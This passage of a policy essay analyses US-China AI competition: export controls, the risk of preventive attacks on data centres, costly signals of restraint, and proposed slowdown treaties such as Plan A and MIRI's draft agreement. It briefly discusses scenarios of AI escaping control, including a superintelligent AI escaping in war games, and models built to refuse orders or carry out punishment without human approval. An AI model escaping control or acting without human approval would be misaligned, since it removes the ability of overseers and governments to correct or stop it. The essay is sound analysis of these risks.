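The lead's length determines how much extra time the leading companies can spend on safety before their rivals catch up. Suppose American companies are nine months ahead and halve their pace, while Chinese companies continue at the original pace. The Chinese companies catch up after 18 months, during which the American companies make nine months' worth of progress. The slowdown has therefore given the American companies nine extra months for safety work. A sharper slowdown would use up the lead sooner but still give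 them nine extra months.

Suppose something also holds the Chinese companies to three-quarters of their old pace. They then need 36 months to catch up, and the American companies gain 18 extra months instead of nine. Slowing the Chinese companies by a quarter doubles the time available for caution, which helps explain why Amodei combines a slowdown at home with restrictions on China.

Automating research would not enlarge this allowance by itself, because it can widen the gap in capability without adding to the lead in time.

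The plan also requires someone to measure the lead, and Bauschard asks what kind of lead counts. One country may have the best model for mathematics while the other has more AI in its factories or better autonomous weapons. He argues that a lead in capability matters only if it changes what one side can do to the other, such as by enabling a cyberattack the victim cannot detect or recover from. Placing higher on a general ranking may not give a country that kind of advantage. This vagueness could weaken the commitment to slow down, since a company that wanted to keep going could always say the lead was too small.

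Anthropic has warned that the American lead is shrinking. Seth (2026), in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*, reported in July that the company blamed unauthorised distillation, the practice of training one model on the outputs of another. If Chinese companies are catching up this way, American companies have less room to slow down. But distillation requires a better model to copy, so if American progress slowed, Chinese companies could draw level this way but would need their own research to pull ahead. The more China's recent gains come from copying, the less dangerous it is for American companies to slow down by more than their lead.

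### Denying a rival the chips

Export controls are the main peaceful way to slow a rival. The United States restricts China's access to the most advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. Companies need large numbers of these chips to train and run models, so a shortage limits both. In a paper on AI leadership in 2028, Anthropic calls computing power the most important ingredient of frontier AI and says these controls are part of the reason democracies have a large advantage in it.

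The policy grew partly out of the racing argument. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, members of the Biden administration came to believe that AGI might arrive soon and suddenly, and that whoever reached it first would gain lasting dominance. They concluded that the United States had to stop China from doing so first, and chips were the obvious chokepoint.

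Automated research might make export controls on chips more effective. A country short of chips can now still hire more researchers. Once AI systems did the research, they would need chips to run, so China's shortage of computing power would also become a shortage of research labour.

By late 2026, President Trump had loosened the controls on some chips, allowing sales to China of Nvidia's advanced H200 chip in exchange for a quarter of the revenue. In CNAS's *Sharper* (2026), a September digest of the think tank's work, Janet Egan and James Sanders warn that such sales threaten a key American advantage. Egan and Michelle Nie put more weight on restricting chipmaking machines, because this limits what China can produce for years rather than what it can buy today. Neither restriction stops distillation, which requires only access to an American model.

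In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published in November, Amodei calls for coordination with China on safety while the United States keeps its export controls. Beijing will be hard to persuade. ABC News (2026) reported in *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* that the state-run Global Times called his September essay a "Cold War playbook". Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute asked what cooperation on frontier safety would look like if the United States also restricted China's access to the computing power that frontier AI needs.

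Amodei notes that the White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, and this at least partly answers Lee's question. Rivals can warn each other of accidents without trusting each other with chips. Limits on automated research would be harder to agree on, because China would have to accept them while the controls kept it behind.

Export controls are far safer than sabotage or bombing because they destroy nothing and a government can lift them. But they do not remove the motive for a preventive attack, and may strengthen it if Chinese leaders conclude that the controls will leave them behind permanently.

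### If China gets there first

The lead may also disappear. In *Superpowers and AGI*, a report for CNAS, Jacob Stokes imagines a world in which AGI is imminent or already exists, without forecasting when it will arrive. He considers the choices each country would face while both pursue AGI, when one is about to achieve it, when only one has it, and when both do.

Besides the intervention exercise described in the previous section, Stokes recommends that the United States prepare to reverse engineer or steal AGI if China gets it first. For a country in second place, theft has an advantage over sabotage because it could close the gap without destroying anything. He also thinks a country would have to turn AGI into wealth, weapons or influence before it gained much power, and that this might not work. If he is right, a country in second place would have some time to respond and less reason to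 attack at once.

Press accounts focused on bombing. Wilkins, relaying the South China Morning Post, wrote that Stokes wanted the United States to prepare for responses up to and including military strikes on Chinese data centres. The report's executive summary does not mention strikes, and Stokes discusses sabotage by physical infiltration or cyberattack in a passage that Wilkins quotes. A serious exercise would probably have to consider air strikes, if only to rule them out, but considering them is different from recommending them.

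The news portal China.com gave Chinese readers the more alarming version, under a headline that translates as *"Extremely Reckless": US Think Tank Proposes "Military Strikes" on Chinese Data Centres* (2026). Chinese officials who read such stories could mistake a planning exercise for a threat and might begin similar planning.

The report also shows how an American strategist reasons when his country is behind. If he thinks sabotage and theft are worth planning for, Chinese strategists who expect the United States to automate AI research first have the same reasons to plan for them.

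### Why a clear lead could provoke an attack

Katzke and Futerman argue that the assumptions used to justify an American race also give China a reason to stop it. For the sake of argument, they accept that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments are well informed and care most about their own survival. On these assumptions, an American project close to success would threaten China's nuclear deterrent, and with it China's survival as an independent power.

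They find only three circumstances in which a state could race without a significant risk of war. Its rivals might not realise how important superintelligence is, but that contradicts the assumption that governments are well informed. The project might remain secret, but it would probably be too large to hide. Or the rivals might believe they could still win, but then the race would have to be close, and nobody could count on an American victory.

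A wider lead gives the leader more time for caution, but it also makes the rival more likely to conclude that it has lost. Bauschard makes the same point about the overwhelming advantage he thinks Amodei wants, which he says "could look like a closing window" to China. He cites a 2025 report in which FP Analytics warned that Chinese leaders might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI if they thought American companies were nearing AGI.

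Katzke and Futerman argue that China might attack the United States despite its nuclear weapons. They say it might judge that a limited cyber or conventional attack would not lead to nuclear war, and might prefer the risk of attacking to permanent insecurity. How much risk it would accept depends on how likely it thinks American dominance is, and American officials who persuade Congress that the winner will take everything may also persuade Beijing.

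A system able to overpower a great power's armed forces would also threaten the state that built it if it escaped control. Katzke and Futerman add that superintelligence would bring a decisive advantage only if its capabilities grew extremely fast, since otherwise other states could keep up. They also expect the risk of losing control to be highest during such rapid growth. Even if the state kept control of the system, the people directing it might gain more power than democratic checks could contain.

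The critique works well against Aschenbrenner and the Commission, who believe that a lead would bring total dominance and urge haste. It is less damaging to Amodei, whose November essay proposes legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, also called an intelligence recursion. Those limits would avoid the sudden jump that Katzke and Futerman think most dangerous. But if AI advances gradually, a Chinese lead of a few months should not bring dominance. Amodei's fear of falling behind therefore makes most sense if China might allow the jump that he wants American companies to forgo.

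### If the rival races anyway

Advocates of racing can reply that American restraint would not stop China. If China raced while the United States held back, the United States would bear the risks of superintelligence and have no control over it. Whether this justifies racing depends on how likely China is to race and how bad it would be for the United States to hold back alone.

The table shows two views of the choice. A higher number means a better outcome for the state making the decision. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use the first pair of rows to represent the racing view. The second pair illustrates Katzke and Futerman's claim that states face a "trust dilemma", in which each would hold back if it trusted the other to do the same.

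| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Racing view: race | 4 | 2 |
| Racing view: hold back | 3 | 0 |
| Trust dilemma: race | 2 | 1 |
| Trust dilemma: hold back | 3 | 0 |

On the racing view, a state does better by racing, whether or not its rival does. In the trust dilemma, racing alone is worse than mutual restraint, because the racer might provoke an attack or lose control of its own AI. Racing is then the better choice only if the rival races too.

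Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that racing may be warranted if the rival is certain to race. But a state might decide to race when it is far from certain of this. With the trust-dilemma numbers, racing is the better choice as soon as the rival is more than 50 per cent likely to race. If a government thinks holding back alone would be much worse, say −3 instead of 0, the threshold falls to 20 per cent. Two governments could both prefer mutual restraint and still race because neither was sure enough that the other would hold back. A RAND model similarly finds that incentives will favour acceleration until states create ways to coordinate.

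This is the best argument for keeping some lead, because nobody can be 80 per cent sure of what China's government will do in five years. But as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out, a state can influence whether its rival races, and an American crash programme would give China a strong reason to start one. They add that races carry dangers besides war and misaligned AI, such as misuse by the winner and a gradual transfer of power to AI systems. The arguments for these dangers rest on different assumptions, so an advocate of racing who rebuts one still has to answer the others.

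Katzke and Futerman think states could solve the trust problem through verification, because a superintelligence project would look very different from civilian AI. That seems optimistic if civilian and military AI are as entangled as Vaynman and Volpe say.

They distinguish a race to superintelligence from the older American policy of preserving a general technological advantage over China. The United States could keep better chips and strong cyber defences without trying to be the first to automate AI research. This would give it some protection if China raced, and would alarm China less than a crash programme.

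### Is China racing to superintelligence?

The case for hurrying is much weaker if China is not trying to build superintelligence. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, argues that the supposed race is largely an American narrative. Rendall and colleagues cite his 2026 book chapter, *The most dangerous fiction*.

The evidence on China's priorities partly supports him. Stokes finds "a messy and still-developing mix" of motives in China's approach to AGI. He thinks AGI is becoming a higher priority for the government, but that it does not guide Chinese AI developers as it does Silicon Valley, and may never. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* likewise reports that Chinese developers are competing along other lines of progress. In the CNAS digest, Ruby Scanlon describes a government push for diffusion, the spread of AI through the economy.

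Chinese companies publish many of their best models for anyone to download. A state that expected its models to bring it sole dominance would have a strong reason to keep them secret. But a country that is behind has other reasons to publish, such as winning users abroad, so these releases are better evidence of China's present strategy than of what it would do if it took the lead.

Public statements from Beijing are harder to interpret. When reporters asked foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun about Amodei's September essay, he said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt the global governance of AI, according to ABC News. The head of the Ministry of State Security has called for faster work on a system to prevent and manage AI security risks. These statements suggest that Chinese leaders take the risks seriously, but a government that was racing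 in secret could make them too.

Chinese experts quoted in the press mostly attacked Amodei's motives. People's Daily Online's *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), a story from the Global Times, quotes an expert who called his rhetoric "hostile" and "groundless". ChinaTechNews' *Anthropic CEO Criticized Over Anti-China AI Stance* (2026) reports that Liu Shaoshan of the Shenzhen Institute of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics suggested Anthropic wanted protection from Chinese open-source competitors. Anthropic's commercial interest in restricting its rivals is a good reason to check its claims about them, but it is not evidence about what Chinese laboratories are trying to build.

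American leaders have been more open about racing. The government's 2025 AI Action Plan has "Winning the Race" in its title, and President Trump said in September 2026 that "whoever wins AI, wins". Chinese officials could cite plenty of evidence that the United States is racing.

It is harder to tell whether China lacks interest in racing or lacks the means. Brookings attributes the direction of Chinese AI partly to constraints on the industry and partly to government policy. If the constraints matter more, China might start racing as soon as it had enough chips, which would support keeping the export controls. If policy matters more, the United States could slow down by more than its present lead without much danger. The H200 sales may provide some evidence, because they could show whether Chinese companies use extra computing power mainly to serve customers or to automate their research.

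## The case for reassurance and agreed limits

Threats of sabotage and an American effort to stay ahead will not reassure a rival that fears for its survival. Two other kinds of proposal are meant to reduce that fear. Some strategists would let AI development continue while the leading state tries to show that it cannot, or will not, use its advantage to crush others. Others want the United States and China to agree to slow down or stop before AI systems take over AI research.

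### Showing restraint

Patell and Guest ask how a government that might gain a decisive strategic advantage could convince other states that it would not "trample" them, meaning use the advantage to end their independence. They focus on the United States and appeal to its self-interest. A preventive war with China would do the United States great harm even if it won, so giving up the option of trampling China could be a small loss by comparison. They address the government rather than the companies building the AI, partly because foreign officials may see little difference between the two. For example, Chinese military researchers treated Google DeepMind's work on AlphaGo, its Go-playing program, as an extension of American state power.

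Assurances alone do little, since an aggressive government would give the same ones. Scholars of international relations therefore look for costly signals, which are statements or actions that involve some loss to the sender. The loss can be political, reputational or monetary, according to a 2023 brief from CSET, the Georgetown centre. Patell and Guest sort these signals by when the state bears the loss and whether its later behaviour changes how much it loses.

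| | The state pays whatever it does later | The bill depends on what it does later |
|---|---|---|
| It pays now | Sunk costs, such as spending money on a show of good faith | Reducible costs, such as a deposit it recovers by keeping its word |
| It pays later | Instalment costs, such as the upkeep of a foreign base | Tying hands, such as a public vow that would be embarrassing to break |

Sunk and instalment costs do not reassure other states. A state about to become dominant wants to avoid a preventive attack whether it is peaceful or aggressive, but an aggressive state wants this more because it looks forward to dominance. It will therefore make any sacrifice that a peaceful state would make. Reducible costs and tied hands are more promising because they penalize a state that breaks its word, but the penalty has to be very large.

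Suppose the United States publicly vows never to threaten China's survival. Once dominant, an aggressive American government would gain 40 from breaking the vow and lose 5 in reputation, so it would come out 35 ahead. Chinese leaders can do this sum in advance, and the vow gives them no reason to call off an attack they were already considering. In Patell and Guest's model, a promise holds only if

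*V* ≤ *m*,

where *V* is the gain from breaking it and *m* is the penalty. Here the penalty would have to rise from 5 to 40. At that level even an aggressive government would keep its promise, and China would no longer need to know which kind of government it was dealing with.

A penalty that large is hard to find, because dominance would make today's penalties seem trivial. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem. If the United States deposited assets worth 50 on this scale and AI then made it ten times as rich, forfeiting them might hurt only as much as losing 5 does now. A bad reputation would matter less to a state that no longer needed other states' cooperation. American voters also might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if the United States profited.

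Patell and Guest also model the risk that the government or its aims will change, which they call the type shift problem. Let *p* be the chance that a restrained government turns into one that would accept the penalty and trample China anyway. China holds back only if

*p* ≤ *C* / *L*,

where, as before, *C* is its expected loss from attacking and *L* is its loss if the United States dominates it. With *C* = 10 and *L* = 40, China can tolerate a 25 per cent chance. If each presidential election had a 15 per cent chance of bringing in such a government, China could tolerate one election but not two, because the combined chance would be about 28 per cent. The model assumes that an attack would certainly work. If it had only an even chance of working, China could tolerate a 50 per cent chance of betrayal.

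### Taking the option away

The United States could also try to make trampling impossible, which Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee. American developers might build AI systems that lack the abilities needed to disarm a great power, or that refuse to use them no matter who gives the order. Nobody yet knows how to make models refuse reliably. China would have to check the models it knew about and satisfy itself that the United States had no secret ones. Even a harmless-looking model might contribute to scientific research that led to new weapons.

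Automated research adds another difficulty, because a model that would never help to attack China might still help to design a successor that would. To prevent this, each generation would have to refuse to build any successor without the same guarantee. A restriction that strong could also prevent developers from correcting a model whose goals turned out to be wrong.

One proposed guarantee is an "active shield", a weapon that can fire only after someone has attacked its owner. A missile that disables itself inside a rival's airspace would be simpler, because a machine can determine its location more easily than it can determine who started a war. Patell and Guest also suggest keeping many American AI chips in a country the United States has little control over. American companies could still use the chips remotely, but the host could seize or destroy them if the United States attacked someone.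 An aggressive American government would then have to strike its real target and the host at the same time.

Patell and Guest think Washington is very unlikely to accept such ideas today. It could soon take weaker steps, such as having developers write respect for sovereignty into the documents that describe how their models should behave, or giving Congress more control over the use of force. Such laws would need careful wording. A 2014 bill on war powers defined a significant armed conflict as combat involving members of the armed forces for more than a week, but a first strike by AI-run weapons might involve no troops and be over in a day. New rules for AI-derived weapons could also backfire by suggesting to China that such weapons were close.

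Still, a promise can be useful without being fully believable. Restraint fails mainly against a rival that is already sure of the worst outcome. Suppose Chinese leaders see a 70 per cent chance that AI can bring dominance, an 80 per cent chance that the United States would be the one to get it, and a 60 per cent chance that it would then trample China. The combined probability is about 34 per cent, which gives an expected loss of about 13 when *L* is 40. That is more than the loss of 10 from attacking, so an attack that was sure to work would look worthwhile. If American measures reduced only the last figure, from 60 to 40 per cent, the expected loss would fall to about 9 and the attack would no longer be worthwhile.

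*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* rates credible commitment as probably the biggest way to reduce the risk of an AI-caused war, and suggests that AI might help by improving lie detection. A good lie detector would expose a bluffing president, but it would not solve the type shift problem, because a sincere president can still lose the next election.

### Resilience instead of threats

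Mazarr thinks the fear that one state will suddenly dominate is mostly mistaken. He expects superintelligence to emerge from many small steps and at different speeds in different fields, and factories and laboratories to take years to turn its ideas into real advantages. He worries more about a growing series of separate dangers, such as AI-assisted terrorism and accidents with AI systems, which neither country could remove by bombing the other's data centres.

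His alternative to MAIM, which he calls Resilient Equilibrium, begins with a formal promise by the United States and China not to attack each other's AI programmes. He accepts that neither would trust the promise very far, but treats it as a base for further steps, such as working together to keep terrorists from making biological weapons with AI. He also wants better intelligence about Chinese progress and enough American investment to avoid falling decisively behind. The main part of his plan is to make the United States more resilient by dispersing, concealing and defending its AI facilities, strengthening its computer security and preparing essential services to keep running during a disaster.

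Mazarr argues that MAIM misreads the Cold War, when peace depended on forces that could survive a first strike, not on a standing threat to launch one. Frelinger and Mueller also draw on the Cold War in their AGI Rideout strategy. In nuclear planning, a force "rides out" an attack if it can absorb it and still respond. They want the United States to build a more robust AI ecosystem and develop ways to counter rivals' AI-enabled weapons as these evolve. Their aim is for the country to avoid strategic disaster however the race to AGI goes and to keep its long-term options open, rather than to win the race or slow it down.

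Resilience helps a government that fears an attack on its data centres much more than one that fears being dominated. If the United States hardens its AI facilities, Chinese leaders have no less reason to fear what comes out of them, and lose some of their ability to stop it. For resilience to reassure China, China would need it too, above all in nuclear forces and military networks that could survive an AI-enabled attack, and the United States would have to tolerate this. American hardening and Chinese resilience both make an attack less attractive, but only Chinese resilience makes China safer. In the inequality from the opening section, it lowers *q*, the chance that American success brings dominance, while American hardening lowers *s*, the chance that an attack works.

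Frelinger and Mueller present their strategy as worthwhile whatever path the transition takes, while Mazarr's depends more on gradual change. He concedes that leaders might think differently if they faced a single sharp threshold, and the full automation of AI research could be one.

### Three proposals to slow down or stop

States could instead agree not to cross such a threshold, or agree to delay crossing it. The most detailed such proposal is *AI 2040: Plan A*, from the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario that ends in disaster. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported the new plan on 9 July. *AI 2040* is a year-by-year story in which action by the American and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The project offers it as a recommendation, not a forecast.

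The most far-reaching proposal is MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which would stop states from building superintelligence until they can do so safely. The philosopher William MacAskill has suggested a much smaller measure in *A global convention to govern the intelligence explosion*, a 2026 note for the research organisation Forethought.

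| | Plan A | MacAskill's convention | MIRI's draft agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it limits | Rapid, automated AI research | All frontier AI development, for one month | Large training runs and research leading towards superintelligence |
| Who verifies | The United States and China audit each other's data centres and chip factories | An expert panel decides when the pause starts, but nobody has a defined role in checking it | Inspectors, along with members' own intelligence services |
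| What happens on breach | The rival disables or destroys the violator's new data centres | A country that does not pause loses its place at the convention | Members take protective action, starting with milder measures |
| Is sabotage the sanction? | Yes, with the target's advance consent | No | Yes, as a last resort, along with military force |

Under Plan A, AI would keep improving, but at a pace both governments accept. Each would regulate its own companies, which would publish nearly everything about how they train models, but not their customers' conversations. *Total research transparency would be nice*, a commentary on the plan, describes how this openness would produce the rules. Each state sees the others' research, objects to what it finds dangerous, and tries to get the rest to ban it. In the mid-2030s, development would pause with AI at about the level of the best human experts.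 Large numbers of these systems would then research how to make more powerful AI trustworthy.

The two governments would first take joint control of new chips, which is feasible because only a few companies design advanced AI chips and only a few factories make them. They would trace existing chips through sales records and move them to licensed data centres that the other side could inspect. Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote some of the scenario's text, reports in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* that the project estimates the governments could find 98.5 per cent of existing chips. The monitoring equipment would take a year or two to develop. The first batch would cost less than $10 billion, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a July 2026 interview with the project's Daniel Kokotajlo.

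Both countries would keep adding chips during the slowdown, so if the agreement broke down, they could race with far more computing power than they had at the start. The plan would therefore give each side the ability to destroy the other's new data centres. The United States might build its centres in Mongolia and China might build its centres in Canada, so that the rival could destroy them without attacking the owner's home territory. The chips could also require regular encrypted messages from the rival to keep running.

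This is close to MAIM, but a treaty authorises the sabotage. A government whose data centres were disabled would know who had done it and why, and would have accepted the rule beforehand. That removes much of the danger that it would mistake a limited act for the start of a war, one of the main weaknesses of covert sabotage.

MacAskill's proposal is far less demanding. The United States would commit in advance to pause frontier AI development for a month once an expert panel declared that an intelligence explosion was beginning. The panel would base its judgement on technical benchmarks, AI investment and economic indicators. During the pause, the United States would host a convention to draft treaties on subjects such as further AI development, new weapons and the ownership of resources in space. Other countries could send delegates if they verifiably paused too and did not steal models,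 though the United States would probably still have the final say.

MacAskill thinks that a leader more than a month ahead would keep its lead despite a month's pause, and would give its rivals less reason to steal its models or attack. But the United States might soon be powerful enough to ignore any treaties it had signed, which is the commitment problem again. MacAskill replies that it might choose to comply anyway, or that the treaties could require further development to take place in an international project. Only the international project would reassure a suspicious government, and it would require a much more ambitious agreement than a month's pause. The convention would also come too late if the intelligence explosion lasted only days or weeks, unless states had arranged for the pause to begin automatically. MacAskill thinks such a fast explosion is very unlikely.

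Another note in the Forethought series recommends that international projects limit only the most dangerous AI abilities, in particular the ability to do AI research, and encourage useful ones such as forecasting. Separating the dangerous abilities from the useful ones may not be technically possible. If it is, such a limit would cover the ability that could turn a small lead into a large one, while leaving most of the AI industry unrestricted.

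MIRI proposes limiting the computing power used in training and restricting research. Inspectors would check that medium-sized training runs used only approved methods. Governments would look for forbidden research by interviewing scientists, encouraging whistleblowers and using their intelligence services. This may be practical because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. MIRI considers this plan better than a race, but acknowledges that the United States would give up its lead, the world would lose some beneficial AI, inspections might leak secrets, and the new powers could help authoritarian governments.

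In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, MIRI's Aaron Scher cites treaties on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and the Montreal Protocol on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, as precedents for his proposal, though he does not present it as ordinary.

### Secret projects and cheaper training

Any of these agreements would fail if a state could build superintelligence in secret. The usual proposal for preventing this is to monitor AI chips. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from an advisory board, treats computing power as one of the most promising things to verify because frontier AI requires it. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack (2025) also finds workable ways to verify many kinds of agreement, though he expects severe political obstacles to detailed rules for mobile AI devices in sensitive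 areas such as weapons.

The AI Futures Project assumes that China would cheat as much as it could. It calculates that a project running on the missing 1.5 per cent of chips would take more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion that brought a decisive advantage. In one branch of the scenario, a secret project has the equivalent of about 500,000 Nvidia H100 chips, while the world has about 200 million.

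The estimate is reliable only if the chip count is accurate, and Kokotajlo worries that smuggling could make it inaccurate. If Chinese companies obtain chips illegally, the Chinese government may not know where they are, and could not prove its good faith to the United States even if it wanted a deal. He would prefer that the United States either enforce its export controls properly or repeal them. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, adds that each side would still have to trust the monitoring hardware, the inspectors and the other side's first declaration of its chips, and that many of the necessary systems do not exist yet.

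Better algorithms are a slower threat but harder to counter. Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing power. Alexander accepts that inspections would stop working once someone could train a dangerous model on a university laboratory's hardware, because a few scattered supercomputers are easy to hide. This is one reason Plan A aims to finish within a decade or two.

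A sudden breakthrough could bring that moment forward. *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* replies that new designs needing far less computing power than frontier systems have been rare, but allows that the risk would be greater if far more effort went into looking for them. Plan A may supply that effort, since it would have up to billions of expert-level AI systems doing research in the 2030s. Auditors could forbid these systems to look for methods that need less computing power, but the systems might find some while working on something else, and open publication would reveal them to any secret project. MIRI's ban on research deals with this problem more directly, but would restrict scientific freedom much more.

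### A faster race if the deal collapses

Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* makes the most damaging criticism of Plan A, which is that the plan slows software progress while letting chips accumulate. Total computing power would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster, so a hundredfold increase makes it about 25 times faster. An explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day by 2040. States would also have a stock of banned algorithms that a state that cheated could start using at once.

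The agreement then depends on whether the injured side would destroy the cheat's data centres in time. It would have to detect the violation within hours or days, and the cheat might already have copied its models elsewhere or disabled the off-switches. Forethought suggests barring each country from keeping forces near its foreign data centres, so that it could not rush to defend them.

If one state breaks the treaty, the other may not want to enforce it by destroying the cheater's data centres. Suppose the United States cheats. If China destroys American data centres, the United States will destroy China's in return, so China can keep its own only by doing nothing. The same fear of retaliation that stops a state from attacking under nuclear deterrence would here stop it from enforcing the treaty.

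The exchange would also weaken China's position. In the scenario, China has a little over half as much computing power as the United States in 2040. Both countries keep their older chips in storage, and if they destroyed everything else, China would have only a tenth as much as the United States. To stop the cheat from rebuilding, each side would also have to destroy the other's chip factories and robots, which by then might make up most of the physical economy. A Chinese leader would accept all this only if he was convinced that a rapid intelligence explosion might end in disaster for everyone. Forethought suggests letting highly reliable AI systems carry out the punishment without human approval. That would make the threat more believable, but a false alarm could then wreck both economies.

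Forethought would instead start by freezing the number of chips and letting software improve slowly. A state that broke such an agreement would have much less computing power to exploit. But software leaks to secret projects more easily than chips do, and Forethought thinks progress through software is probably harder to make safe than progress through larger models. Its best argument is that states could start building chips if the freeze went badly, whereas few governments would agree to demolish factories they had already built.

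The criticism matters most to people who think the present course is fairly safe. If a race already has a 99 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe, a failed deal that speeds it up does little further harm, but if the chance is 10 per cent, a failed Plan A could be much worse than no plan. Forethought also worries that China would have caught up by the time a deal collapsed and might win the race that followed. It still supports the basic idea of a negotiated slowdown.

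### Would the governments agree?

The AI Futures Project puts the chance of something like Plan A at 5 to 20 per cent. Kokotajlo believes Chinese leaders mostly do not take loss of control seriously and think time is on their side, which would give them no reason to bargain. They might change their minds if they concluded that America's advantage in chips would keep them behind. He thinks the United States is more likely than China to take the risk seriously but probably less likely to want a deal, because it is ahead.

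A deal would be easiest if both countries were unsure who would win, or if something frightened them equally. In about 100 war games that Kokotajlo's group has run, players representing the two countries quite often agreed to shut down AI together, but usually too late, after a superintelligent AI had escaped control. Kokotajlo compares these agreements to the alliance between the United States and the Soviet Union, which hardly anyone would have proposed before Germany invaded the Soviet Union in 1941.

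Kokotajlo now thinks his plan relied too heavily on a bargain with China. He would start with American regulation, perhaps by requiring AI companies to spend 80 per cent of their computing power on serving customers and 20 per cent on research and training. He guesses this would slow progress by 25 to 50 per cent. Because Chinese companies copy many of their ideas from American ones, he expects that they would slow down too and catch up only a little. If China raced ahead anyway, the United States could ask for a treaty. This approach requires no prior agreement, and it would let the Chinese government observe some American restraint.

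Agreements are also harder to keep than to sign. Friedman notes that governments can use monitoring to learn whether a rival is cheating, but monitoring cannot give either side a reason to stay in the agreement once technology, leaders and relative power have changed. The record of arms control supports him. In 2023 Russia suspended its participation in New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, and the treaty expired in 2026. The United States withdrew from the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran after only a few years. Alexander concludes that states should make quick use of the time a deal gives them, but under Plan A they would also be accumulating chips throughout that time.

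Official contact between the two governments has been much more modest than these proposals. American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss the risks of AI, and that November Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The planned AI incident hotline that Amodei mentioned in his November 2026 essay could keep an accident or a rogue AI system from being mistaken for an attack. It would not limit how fast either country automated its research or require either to let the other inspect its data centres.

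## The case that states will hold back from attack

No agreement between the United States and China limits automated AI research. If one of them automated it first, peace would depend on the other deciding that an attack was not worth the risk. Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that a great power would stand by. But in a RAND working paper, *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) conclude that the probability of war over AGI is low in absolute terms. Governments have faced a similar choice over rivals' nuclear programmes and have usually left them alone.

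### What a government would weigh

Burdette and Demelash do not try to forecast the technology. They ask what rapid progress towards AGI would do to international politics if it continued. The newsletter Import AI lists the four variables in their framework:

1. the shift in the balance of power that a government expects
2. how well the available means of prevention would work
3. what those means would cost
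4. whether the government thinks that conflict with the rival is coming anyway.

The first three correspond roughly to terms in the opening section's inequality. The expected shift determines *q* and *L*, effectiveness is *s*, and cost is *C*.

Burdette and Demelash think an attack is most likely if leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect the change to be quick and the first country's advantage to last. Much depends on whether they expect it to last. If Chinese leaders expected to copy an American breakthrough within a year, they would have one dangerous year to get through and might decide to wait rather than bomb.

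A state could try to stop a rival with malware, a raid on a data centre or a blockade of its chip supply. The methods most likely to do serious damage are also the most likely to start a war, so a government has to find one that does enough damage without too great a risk of war.

The fourth variable has two effects. A government that expects a war with its rival has more to fear from the rival's success and less to lose by fighting now. Suppose an attack would bring a loss of 10 on the scale used earlier, and there is an even chance of an equally damaging war later if nobody attacks. If attacking now would replace that later war, it adds an expected loss of only 5. At present, neither Washington nor Beijing behaves as if war were certain. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their officials to set up a channel for further talks, according to CNAS.

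One reason to expect restraint is that an attack becomes attractive only if four conditions hold together: the rival's success looks disastrous, the attack looks workable, the harm the attacker would suffer looks tolerable, and the rival looks hostile. If each condition had an even chance of being met, and they were independent, all four would be met about 6 per cent of the time. They are not independent, because a leader who expects a hostile rival to dominate his country will tolerate much more harm from an attack. The true figure could therefore be well above 6 per cent.

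Nuclear weapons make attacking a rival much riskier. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over an activity that looks harmless.

### The state that already has AGI

Burdette and Demelash examine three scenarios and find that a state is more likely to launch a preventive attack to keep its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting one. They keep this conclusion in a revised version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. Most of the debate is about the opposite danger, that a country falling behind will attack the leader.

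The leader might be more tempted to attack. A state that already has AGI knows what the technology can do, and it may also have better weapons and better defences against retaliation. A state that is behind has to attack a stronger opponent based on a forecast.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the state that is behind puts *q* at 0.5 and *L* at 40, but gives an attack only a 0.3 chance of working. The left side of the inequality is then 6, which does not justify an attack that costs 10. The state with the monopoly has less to lose, say 20, because its rival would only be catching up. But suppose it puts *q* at 0.9 and the chance of success at 0.7, and its technology has reduced the cost of attacking to 6. The left side is then 12.6, so it would attack.

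If this is right, the promises of restraint that Patell and Guest want from the United States would also have to prevent it from attacking China after the United States had succeeded and China was about to catch up.

### How uncertainty affects the decision

Policymakers have never dealt with superintelligence and have little concrete evidence about it, so Rendall and colleagues think they are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. That could make them careless about AI escaping control, but it also makes them less likely to start a war over it. *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, from the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, reaches a similar conclusion on military grounds. It argues that AGI on the battlefield would face many of the obstacles that already make decisive victory between great powers difficult. If policymakers agree, preventive conflict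 over AGI should be unlikely.

Both arguments depend on what leaders believe, and beliefs can change. Import AI points out that officials who understand how powerful AI could become may prepare for it better, but may also be more willing to attack a country that is close to building it.

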